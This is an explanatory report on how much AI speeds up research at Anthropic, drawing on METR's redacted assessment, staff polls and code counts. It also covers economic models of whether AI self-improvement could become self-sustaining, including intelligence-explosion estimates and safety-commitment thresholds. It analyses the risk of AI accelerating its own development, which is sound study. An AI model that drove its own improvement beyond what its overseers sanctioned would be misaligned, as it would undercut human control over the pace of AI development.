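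## Measurements of how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory

An agent that improves a training script or its own tools does only a small part of an AI laboratory's work. Its staff also collect data, decide which experiments to run on scarce chips, wait for results and debate them. A large gain in one of these activities may hardly change when the next model is ready or how good it is. Another approach is to measure how fast the laboratory's models improve.

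In autumn 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. No other outside group has published such a close study of a leading laboratory's pace, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The findings appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR staff worked on from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores, figures on training compute and staffing, internal surveys, counts of merged code and records of its spending on AI agents. METR's list of this material, which the blogger Zvi reprints, also includes data on how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips. The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees as well.

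Some of the benchmark scores belong to models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to these models. Anthropic also turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. METR could question the scores and analyse them in its own way, but it relied mostly on Anthropic's measurements.

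METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Zvi notes that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

### From a capability index to an acceleration factor

METR's main public figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research group Epoch AI developed the original, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted it for internal use, and its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

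Both versions use item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. With a = 0.2, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one that is 5 points better scores 73%, and one that is 10 points better scores 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together. A chatbot from 2023 and an agent from 2026 then get places on the same scale even if they had few tests in common, as long as other models took tests from both periods.

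The next step is to plot each model's capability against its date and fit one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones:

acceleration factor = slope after October 2025 / slope before October 2025

Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives an example with invented numbers. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the factor is 2. The factor compares Anthropic's progress with its own past progress, not with the progress it would have made in 2026 without AI.

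METR's estimate is 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. The interval is wide because a laboratory produces only a few important models a year. The system card (safety report) for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. The difference therefore comes from a few recent data points.

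An index of this kind also has no natural unit, unlike a running time. The formula and the benchmarks determine whether the step from 150 to 160 is as big as the step from 140 to 150. If the newest benchmarks spread strong models further apart, the line would get steeper even if the pace of research hadn't changed. Outsiders can't test for this because most of the benchmarks are private.

### Other ways to draw the line

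METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and different sets of benchmarks and models. Lorica reports that the results ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that most were close to 2x.

The factor falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its earlier models were less closely tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, part of its recent pace comes from having started behind, since a laboratory in that position can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, even without AI systems doing research.

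The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4x, but for a different reason. Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than its earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Using the same invented old pace of 15 points a year, a rise of 28.5 points in the year after October 2025 would be 1.9 times the old pace. If 7.5 of those points came from the jump, the other 21 would be 1.4 times the old pace. Anthropic's models would be equally good on either account, but the forecasts for the following year would be very different, because the jump doesn't repeat unless Anthropic scales up by a similar amount again.

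With so few models, a one-off jump is hard to distinguish from a faster trend, and this was already a problem before Mythos. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress across the industry. On three of them, models that reason at length before answering showed both a one-off jump and a trend 2 to 3 times as fast as that of other models. However, several other curves fitted almost as well, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch AI links the change to heavier use of reinforcement learning and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. A new method can therefore speed up capability gains whether or not AI helped to invent it.

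Rodriguez relays a reply to Ord from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main part of the evidence that Anthropic let it publish. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Rodriguez also mentions an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, who tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced by it. His check supports the trend in the scores, but it can't test the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

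METR is less certain overall than the confidence interval suggests. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3x or 3x, and some of its staff disagree with the majority. These figures all concern tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrast these with "messy" tasks that are harder to define, where progress may have been slower. METR also gives reasons why the index might be too low, for instance that its growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

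Overall, AI has probably sped up work at Anthropic. Whether to put the speedup closer to 1.4x or 2x depends mostly on how one treats Mythos and on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### The 80% credited to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, so the earlier trend already includes the effect of that growth. Compute could have made the trend steeper only by growing faster than before, and METR concluded from the figures it saw that this had not happened. This doesn't fully answer Ord's objection, because compute can grow at a steady average rate while one unusually large training run uses a big share of it.

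According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. In interviews, many researchers said that AI had sped up their area a lot. One said the team had found promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude".

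METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the additional speed, one can work out the effect of AI itself. Let the old pace be 1 and the current pace 2:

additional speed from AI = 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8

pace without AI = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2

acceleration compared with no AI = 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67x

METR's central figures imply that Anthropic progresses about 1.67 times as fast as it would without AI. The same calculation gives about 1.2x if the total factor is 1.3x, and about 2.1x if it is 3x. These figures are better for judging AI's contribution than the doubling reported in headlines, but they depend entirely on the 80% figure.

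The 80% is much less certain than the doubling. The timing is weak support because METR itself believes that other causes played a large role in late 2025, just when the line became steeper. Anthropic made a similar point about Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about that model's jump in capability, quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance. The post adds that more training compute probably helped too. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but did not publish details of the advance.

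METR and Anthropic could both be right if people caused most of the early acceleration and AI became the main cause during 2026. The 80% would then describe only the latest months, and much of the steep part of the curve, on which the 1.9x is based, would come from a period when AI contributed less.

METR reached its figure partly by ruling out other causes, which works only if it considered all of them. It could easily have missed better teamwork or a series of small human discoveries. Measuring AI's contribution directly would require taking AI tools away from randomly chosen teams and comparing their progress with that of the other teams. No laboratory has published such a trial, and a laboratory that believes its tools double its speed has little reason to run one.

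### Redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to state whether they depended on the removed parts. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

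Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

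His argument is reasonable if the removed passages describe training methods. It is less convincing for totals, such as the percentage of the acceleration that comes from more efficient code, since a rival would learn little from that number. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. It was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors, but too much acceleration would trigger its safety commitments.

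Under those commitments, Anthropic is supposed to take specific security and monitoring steps by the time AI helps it make two years of progress in one. Its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than 2x. METR judged that this report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5x or more. METR calculated 1.97x from Anthropic's private numbers, according to Rodriguez.

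The index's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x is too wide to show whether the true factor is above or below 2, so a threshold of exactly 2 was bound to be disputed. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

### Why Anthropic's other figures are so different

Anthropic has published other figures on AI's role in its work, and most seem more dramatic than a doubling. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

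| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80%, May 2026 | Share of the code, whatever it is worth |
| Code merged per day | 8x the level of 2021 to 2024, spring 2026 | Amount of code |
| Research work that Claude leads | 26%, August 2026 | Share of the work, as rated with Anthropic's own models |
| Staff polls | About 12x, October 2026 | People's guesses about their own productivity |
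| Capability index | 1.9x, since October 2025 | How fast the models' scores rise |

Claude's share of the work does not directly measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of the research in no time at all, and people took as long as before over the remaining 74%, the research as a whole would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps people with the work they lead themselves. METR's interviews suggest that this help matters more now than anything Claude does alone. The effect could also be smaller, because some of the work Claude leads may be experiments that no one would have bothered with before.

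The amount of code is more informative, but only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concludes from the eightfold increase that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

A simple version of the reasoning uses a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas. Suppose code counts for 40% of a researcher's output and everything else for 60%, which are invented shares:

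output = code^0.4 × everything else^0.6

Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, gives 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3 times the output. If Claude writes twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the useful increase is only fourfold, and the estimate drops to 4^0.4 ≈ 1.7. A moderate change in how wordy the code is would bring the estimate below 2x, and Anthropic hasn't published a measure of how wordy Claude's code is.

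Doubling researchers' output doesn't double the laboratory's pace, because most ideas need an experiment on chips. An AI tool might write the experiment's code in ten minutes, but the training run still takes two days. To double its pace, the laboratory would also need more chips or better-chosen experiments.

### What staff say about their own speed

The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls at Anthropic of people with access to its most capable internal model. It is about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The reported figure for Mythos Preview was 4x, and *wunan's shortform* cites a median of 2x from a still earlier system card. METR treats the 12x as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

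Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the 4x claim, taken literally, is very unlikely to be true. It would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI if all its technical employees thought, wrote, coded and held meetings at four times their normal speed.

Employees can still be honest, and even accurate, about the part of the job they have in mind. Suppose a project takes ten days, with one day of planning, four of coding and five of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes 1 + 0.33 + 5 = 6.33 days, a speedup of 1.6x, but a programmer on the project might well answer "12x". A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* makes the same point about whole organisations, which can move only as fast as their next bottleneck allows. Many employees could be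 more than four times as fast without the company moving much faster.

People also misjudge how long their own work takes. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects and could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That trial used tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so its finding of a slowdown is out of date. METR's follow-up, in early 2026, pointed to a speedup. But by then many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the follow-up may have underestimated the speedup. The earlier result still matters as a warning about self-reports, because a better tool doesn't improve its user's sense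 of how long work takes.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had increased their speed by a median of 3x, but the value of their work by only 1.4x to 2x. Both estimates can be right, because people using AI also do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who makes six charts instead of two has tripled their output, but the four extra charts may be worth less than the first two. METR also found reasons to think that even the estimates of value were too high.

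In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that AI was not yet close to replacing its researchers. METR (2026) objected in its review that the survey provided little information about the level of risk, because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. The same weaknesses apply when someone uses such a survey to argue that AI is transforming the company.

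### Research without people

Whether AI can do research on its own is a different question from how much it helps. METR understands that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of AI doing so.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this outside the large laboratories. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

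Two papers are a tiny sample, and newer models may do better. But the pattern fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where people still choose the direction and AI does a growing share of the work that follows. Counting code or completed tasks can also mislead, because by that measure the agents in this study did nearly all the work, yet they didn't produce research that the experts would accept.

OpenAI reports a risk level instead of a speed. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has a section on AI self-improvement. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the High level, while GPT-6.2 Sol falls short of it. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, High meant roughly that a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The rating is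 a judgement about what the model can do, and it is compatible with a wide range of speedups. A laboratory full of such assistants might progress 1.2 or 3 times as fast, depending on what else holds it back.

### The missing share for faster code and better chips

None of these public figures shows how much of the acceleration comes from AI-written kernels, more efficient training code or AI-designed circuits. The 80% covers everything AI does at Anthropic, from debugging to suggesting experiments. METR's doubling therefore doesn't prove that improvements like AlphaEvolve's have started to compound.

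A rough calculation suggests that their contribution is small unless the gains are much larger than those Google has reported. Faster training code has about the same effect as owning more chips. Suppose a laboratory's training compute grows fourfold each year, an invented figure. A kernel that gives it 1% more training from the same chips, about what Google reported for Gemini, puts it ahead by

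ln(1.01) / ln(4) ≈ 0.007 years

or between two and three days. A gain of 25%, which Meta reported for training an advertising model on its own chip, would put it ahead by about two months. Both are one-off gains. To keep up a doubled pace in this way, the laboratory would need another fourfold gain in efficiency every year, which the hardware limit would soon rule out.

The calculation leaves out an indirect effect. Faster code also shortens experiments, so researchers can try more ideas in a week, and one of those ideas may be a much better training method. That could be worth far more than the chip time saved. But this gain also depends on someone, human or AI, having good ideas to test, which makes it even harder to estimate how much of it came from the faster kernel.

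Better chips are unlikely to explain the change in Anthropic's pace that began in October 2025. OpenAI's Jalapeño is an inference chip, and most of its production is still to come. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, among other chips, and some TPUs contain AlphaChip layouts. But Google sent the Trillium generation to the factory in 2022, so any benefit from those layouts was already on its way long before the change.

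Anthropic could settle part of this without revealing its methods. It showed METR data that included the history of its compute utilisation and of its efficiency in training and inference. From that data, it could publish separate figures for the gains from faster code and from better training methods, and state how much of each it credits to AI.

A new rule at Anthropic might also provide some evidence. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches' critical commentary on an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. If Anthropic recorded its teams' progress before and after they got the new model, it would learn something about that model's effect, though two weeks is very short for research and every team would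 still have the previous model. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. The delay lowers the slope of the index even if AI helps as much as ever, so the next acceleration factor will be harder to interpret than the last.

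## Economic models of whether the gains can feed on themselves

If a 1% gain helps a laboratory find a 0.5% gain, which leads to a 0.25% gain, and so on, the total never exceeds 2%. Each gain helps produce the next, but the later ones soon become too small to matter. If each gain is instead 90% as large as the one before, the total approaches 10%. If each is larger than the one before, the total has no limit, and progress accelerates until something else holds it back.

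Let r be the size of each gain relative to the one before. For r below 1:

total gain = first gain / (1 − r)

Economists try to infer r from how fast AI has progressed and how much research that took, because nobody can observe r directly in an AI laboratory.

### The research growth model

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A. If better methods let a laboratory train an equally good model with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. In a common version of the model:

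growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

- S is research effort, which includes people, AI agents and the computing power for experiments.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at a given moment. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder research gets as the easy ideas run out. With β = 0.5, the same effort produces half the pace once efficiency has quadrupled.
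- c is a constant.

If S stays fixed and β is above zero, progress slows. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research to keep progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that find the same pattern in software and AI.

The picture changes if AI does the research. In the simplest version, a laboratory that doubles its efficiency gets twice as much AI research from the same chips, so S rises in proportion to A. The formula then becomes:

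growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, quadrupling efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 4^0.3, or about 1.5. If the two values are swapped, the growth rate falls to about two thirds of its previous level.

Neither λ nor β is easy to measure, but their ratio is enough to tell which case applies. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates, the effect of extra effort must have just cancelled the effect of harder ideas. So:

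λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of S

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled each year, because staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The table applies that assumption to the estimates of algorithmic progress they collected. (Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training a language model.)

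| Estimated algorithmic progress | What the estimate covers | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5x a year | Pre-training of frontier models | 0.8 |
| 3x a year | Pre-training | 1.0 |
| 3.5x a year | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10x a year | All stages of training, a newer estimate | 2.1 |

The estimated ratios fall on both sides of 1. They also depend on how fast effort, S, grew. If it had only doubled each year, every ratio would be about 1.6 times as high. But effort may have grown much faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

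We can't tell from the historical data whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down. The data also come mostly from a time when people did nearly all the research, and the model assumes that a unit of AI effort helps as much as a unit of human effort did.

### What a 1% gain is worth in days

If a laboratory's computing power grows fourfold a year, the 1% saving in Gemini's training time is worth two to three days of that growth. One can also compare it with progress in algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, ordinary progress brings an equal saving in

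ln(1/0.99) / ln(3) = 0.0091 years

or about 3.3 days. At 6x a year, a value in the middle of the published range, it takes about 2 days. (This treats a second of chip time saved by a faster kernel as equal to one saved by a better training method. Some estimates of algorithmic progress count only the arithmetic a model needs, so they would miss the kernel altogether.)

Ten 1% savings are worth about 33 days of algorithmic progress at the 3x rate. A laboratory would need about 109 such savings, or roughly two a week, to match a year of progress. An AI system that tunes every part of the training code might manage that for a while, until it reaches the hardware limit. If kernels now run at half the possible speed, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the remaining factor of two is a one-time gain worth about seven and a half months at the 3x rate.

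The conversion also leaves out the engineers' freed time. If automated kernel work frees 20 people in a laboratory with a technical staff of 1,000, the labour available for other research grows by 2%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, effort rises by about 0.7%. With λ/β = 1, this eventually makes algorithms 0.7% more efficient, which is worth about another two days. The staff numbers are invented, but the example shows that the freed time can matter about as much as the kernel itself.

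Another omission is probably more important. According to an estimate in the same paper, 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% went into experiments. If a laboratory is short of chips, a kernel that also speeds up experiments therefore helps much more than one that speeds up only the final run.

### When chips are scarcer than researchers

The growth model combines people, AI agents and chips in a single number, S. But AI agents could soon supply far more labour than the available chips can support with experiments. Economists describe this situation with a production function. Let L be research labour, human and AI together, and E the computing power for experiments. Both start at 1 and count equally:

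research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. When σ is close to 0, the two work like bicycle frames and wheels, and a pile of extra frames is useless. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies:

research output = 2 / (1/L + 1/E)

If E stays at 1, doubling the labour raises output from 1 to 1.33, and multiplying the labour by ten raises output to 1.82. As L grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero and output approaches 2, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double output.

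| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, for frontier AI research. Its two models gave opposite results. In the main model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a limited supply of chips need not stop an acceleration. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is about 0, so extra labour can hardly make up for a lack of computing power.

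This choice matters a great deal. If a laboratory's research compute grows tenfold while the largest models also need ten times as much compute to train, it can run ten times as many experiments of the old size but no more at full scale. How much the extra compute helps its researchers depends on how much they can learn from small models. The data, especially on research compute and wages, were too poor to decide between the two economic models.

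METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled gives some indirect evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster algorithms must be improving to explain the doubling. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study or see the unredacted report.) Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so algorithms must account for all of the additional speed. If they supplied half of the old pace, they must now improve 3 times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

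Both figures are above 2, the most that unlimited labour could achieve with σ = 0.5. So if METR's doubling is real and AI caused nearly all of it, either labour and chips at Anthropic are easier to substitute for each other than σ = 0.5 implies, or AI has also made experiments need less compute. But if the true acceleration is 1.4x, as Toby Ord argues, algorithms only need to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is possible with σ = 0.5.

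METR also looked directly for bottlenecks and, in a passage Zvi quotes, says it saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, computing power or data would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as new information came in, and it isn't confident in its view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

### Does faster code remove the bottleneck?

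Eth and Davidson (2025) had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms could offset a shortage of chips. Such algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed number of chips can support more and more research. In the example above, software that halves the compute each experiment needs has the same effect as doubling E, and the limit rises from 2 to 4.

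Faster kernels get more computation from existing chips, so they are more useful under a chip shortage than their few days of progress suggest. But this works only until the kernels approach the hardware limit. After that, researchers need methods that require less arithmetic, or ways to learn more from smaller experiments.

It's also unclear whether such methods would work on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Gundlach and others, which found that many past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If training compute stopped growing, such improvements would eventually bring no further benefit. But laboratories may have found mostly large-scale methods because they expected to keep getting more chips. With a fixed supply, they would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

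People can become a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that a laboratory can achieve when AI can do only a share α of the research tasks, however much computing power it has:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is human labour only, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With σ = 0.5 and half the tasks automated, capacity can rise at most fourfold, because the tasks that still need people limit it even when people spend all their time on them. With 90% automated, the limit is 100-fold.

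A faster kernel lets a laboratory run more AI agents, which brings it closer to this limit, but only a more capable model can raise α. Once people are the bottleneck, even many speedups therefore cannot replace a better model.

### The software loop and the chip loop

AI can also help design better chips, which would directly ease the shortage of computing power. But unlike a new kernel, a new circuit must be taped out, manufactured and installed before it can be used. For OpenAI's Jalapeño, most production is expected about two years after the first tape-out.

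*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop using this delay, the strength of the feedback, and the growing difficulty of further improvements. The delay matters even when the feedback is strong. If each round makes research 1.2 times as productive, six rounds roughly triple its productivity. That takes half a year if each round lasts a month, but twelve years if each round lasts two years.

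The circuit improvements reported so far also add far less computing power than companies gain by buying more chips. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a change that gives every chip 4% more computing power adds about as much as 12 days of that growth, and only once the new chips have replaced the old ones.

That creates a third loop, through customers. Better models bring in more revenue, which AI companies spend on chips and data for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues consider this loop slower than the software loop, but it is already operating, since these companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. It could accelerate AI progress even if AI agents never wrote a useful kernel. It depends on customers and investors continuing to pay, and on finding enough electricity and sites for data centres.

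So any sudden acceleration would have to come mainly from software. Chips would determine how far it could go and whether it could continue for years.

### The case for strong feedback

Eth and Davidson argue that once AI can do all of AI research, feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Their argument doesn't require AI to design chips, because a laboratory can run the automated researchers on the chips it already has, and each software improvement gives it more or better researchers. If λ exceeds β, each round of improvement is faster than the last.

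Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) extends the argument. It gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would fit more than ten years into one. These probabilities are the researchers' judgements, informed by a model with uncertain inputs.

Achieving three years of AI progress in under a year through software alone would require a very large efficiency gain, because progress normally also comes from more chips. If algorithms improve threefold and training compute grows fourfold each year, their combined effect is a 12-fold gain per year, or 12^3 = 1,728-fold over three years. Software would have to become about 1,728 times more efficient to match that without more chips. Perfect kernels might contribute a factor of two. Nearly all the rest would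 have to come from new architectures, training methods and data, where there is much less evidence of AI's contribution.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. He says a persistent system can find many easy results in both fields that people have missed. This is plausible for improvements to existing methods. The comparison is least convincing for ideas that work only at full scale, because testing them takes a full-scale training run, which a mathematical proof doesn't need.

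METR's result supports part of the argument. If AI has doubled the pace of research while people still direct it, then AI can have a substantial effect without full automation. But the result doesn't show that λ exceeds β, since a large increase in AI effort would raise the pace for a time even if ideas were rapidly getting harder to find.

### The case for weak feedback

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop's strength corresponds to r, then r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and an initial gain of 1% would grow to a total of 1.1 to 1.25%.

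Naam's September 2026 essay relies partly on OpenAI data that show AI automating only short pieces of research. Naam argues that each increase in capability adds less speed than the last, and that faster progress will take exponentially more chips and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

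METR has direct evidence of such diminishing returns. In July 2026 it compared the cost of agent and human work on the nanoGPT speedrun. Interviews with contributors suggested that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. An agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. Prime Intellect's agents slowed down similarly. However, METR's cost curve comes from a single agent run, and a better model may keep finding improvements for longer.

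Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating yet. METR's later report weakens this argument considerably, at least for Anthropic and for tasks that a computer can grade. It barely weakens Naam's other arguments, because ideas can get harder to find even during an acceleration, and Cotra thinks they do. As the easy improvements run out sooner, Anthropic needs more and more help from AI just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace took 4 to 9 times as much research labour at first, and may now take about 10 times as much.

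Some critics think money explains more of the acceleration than METR allows. *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which answers part of the objection but doesn't address spending on running agents. If Anthropic runs many more agents each month, research effort rises because the company pays for it, as it would if Anthropic hired more people. AI would still cause the faster progress, but the feedback loop would depend on Anthropic's budget.

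### Not yet strong enough, but strengthening

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop itself. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues without more people or chips, multiplies three things:

r = (λ/β) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency)

The first factor is set to 1, and the last is estimated from how scores on Epoch's index of model capability have risen with training compute. A model gains about 6.5 points each time training compute or algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold (a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm). For r to reach 1, each additional point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

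To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. For the end, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview, though they consider it very likely too high. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Put into the formula, it gives

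r = 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

so a lasting 1% increase in research effort would end as an increase of about 2.3%. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is probably getting stronger.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the real productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about 1.6x. The table repeats the calculation for both gains and two of the earlier values of λ/β.

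| Productivity gain over 16 points | r if λ/β = 1 | r if λ/β = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 4x | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The lowest value is close to Naam's estimate, and the highest means the loop is already self-sustaining. All four leave out the chips that experiments need, which probably biases them upward. Todd estimates that a 1.6x gain in labour speeds up overall progress only about 1.2x, and reports that Anthropic expects less than 2x even from a 4x gain.

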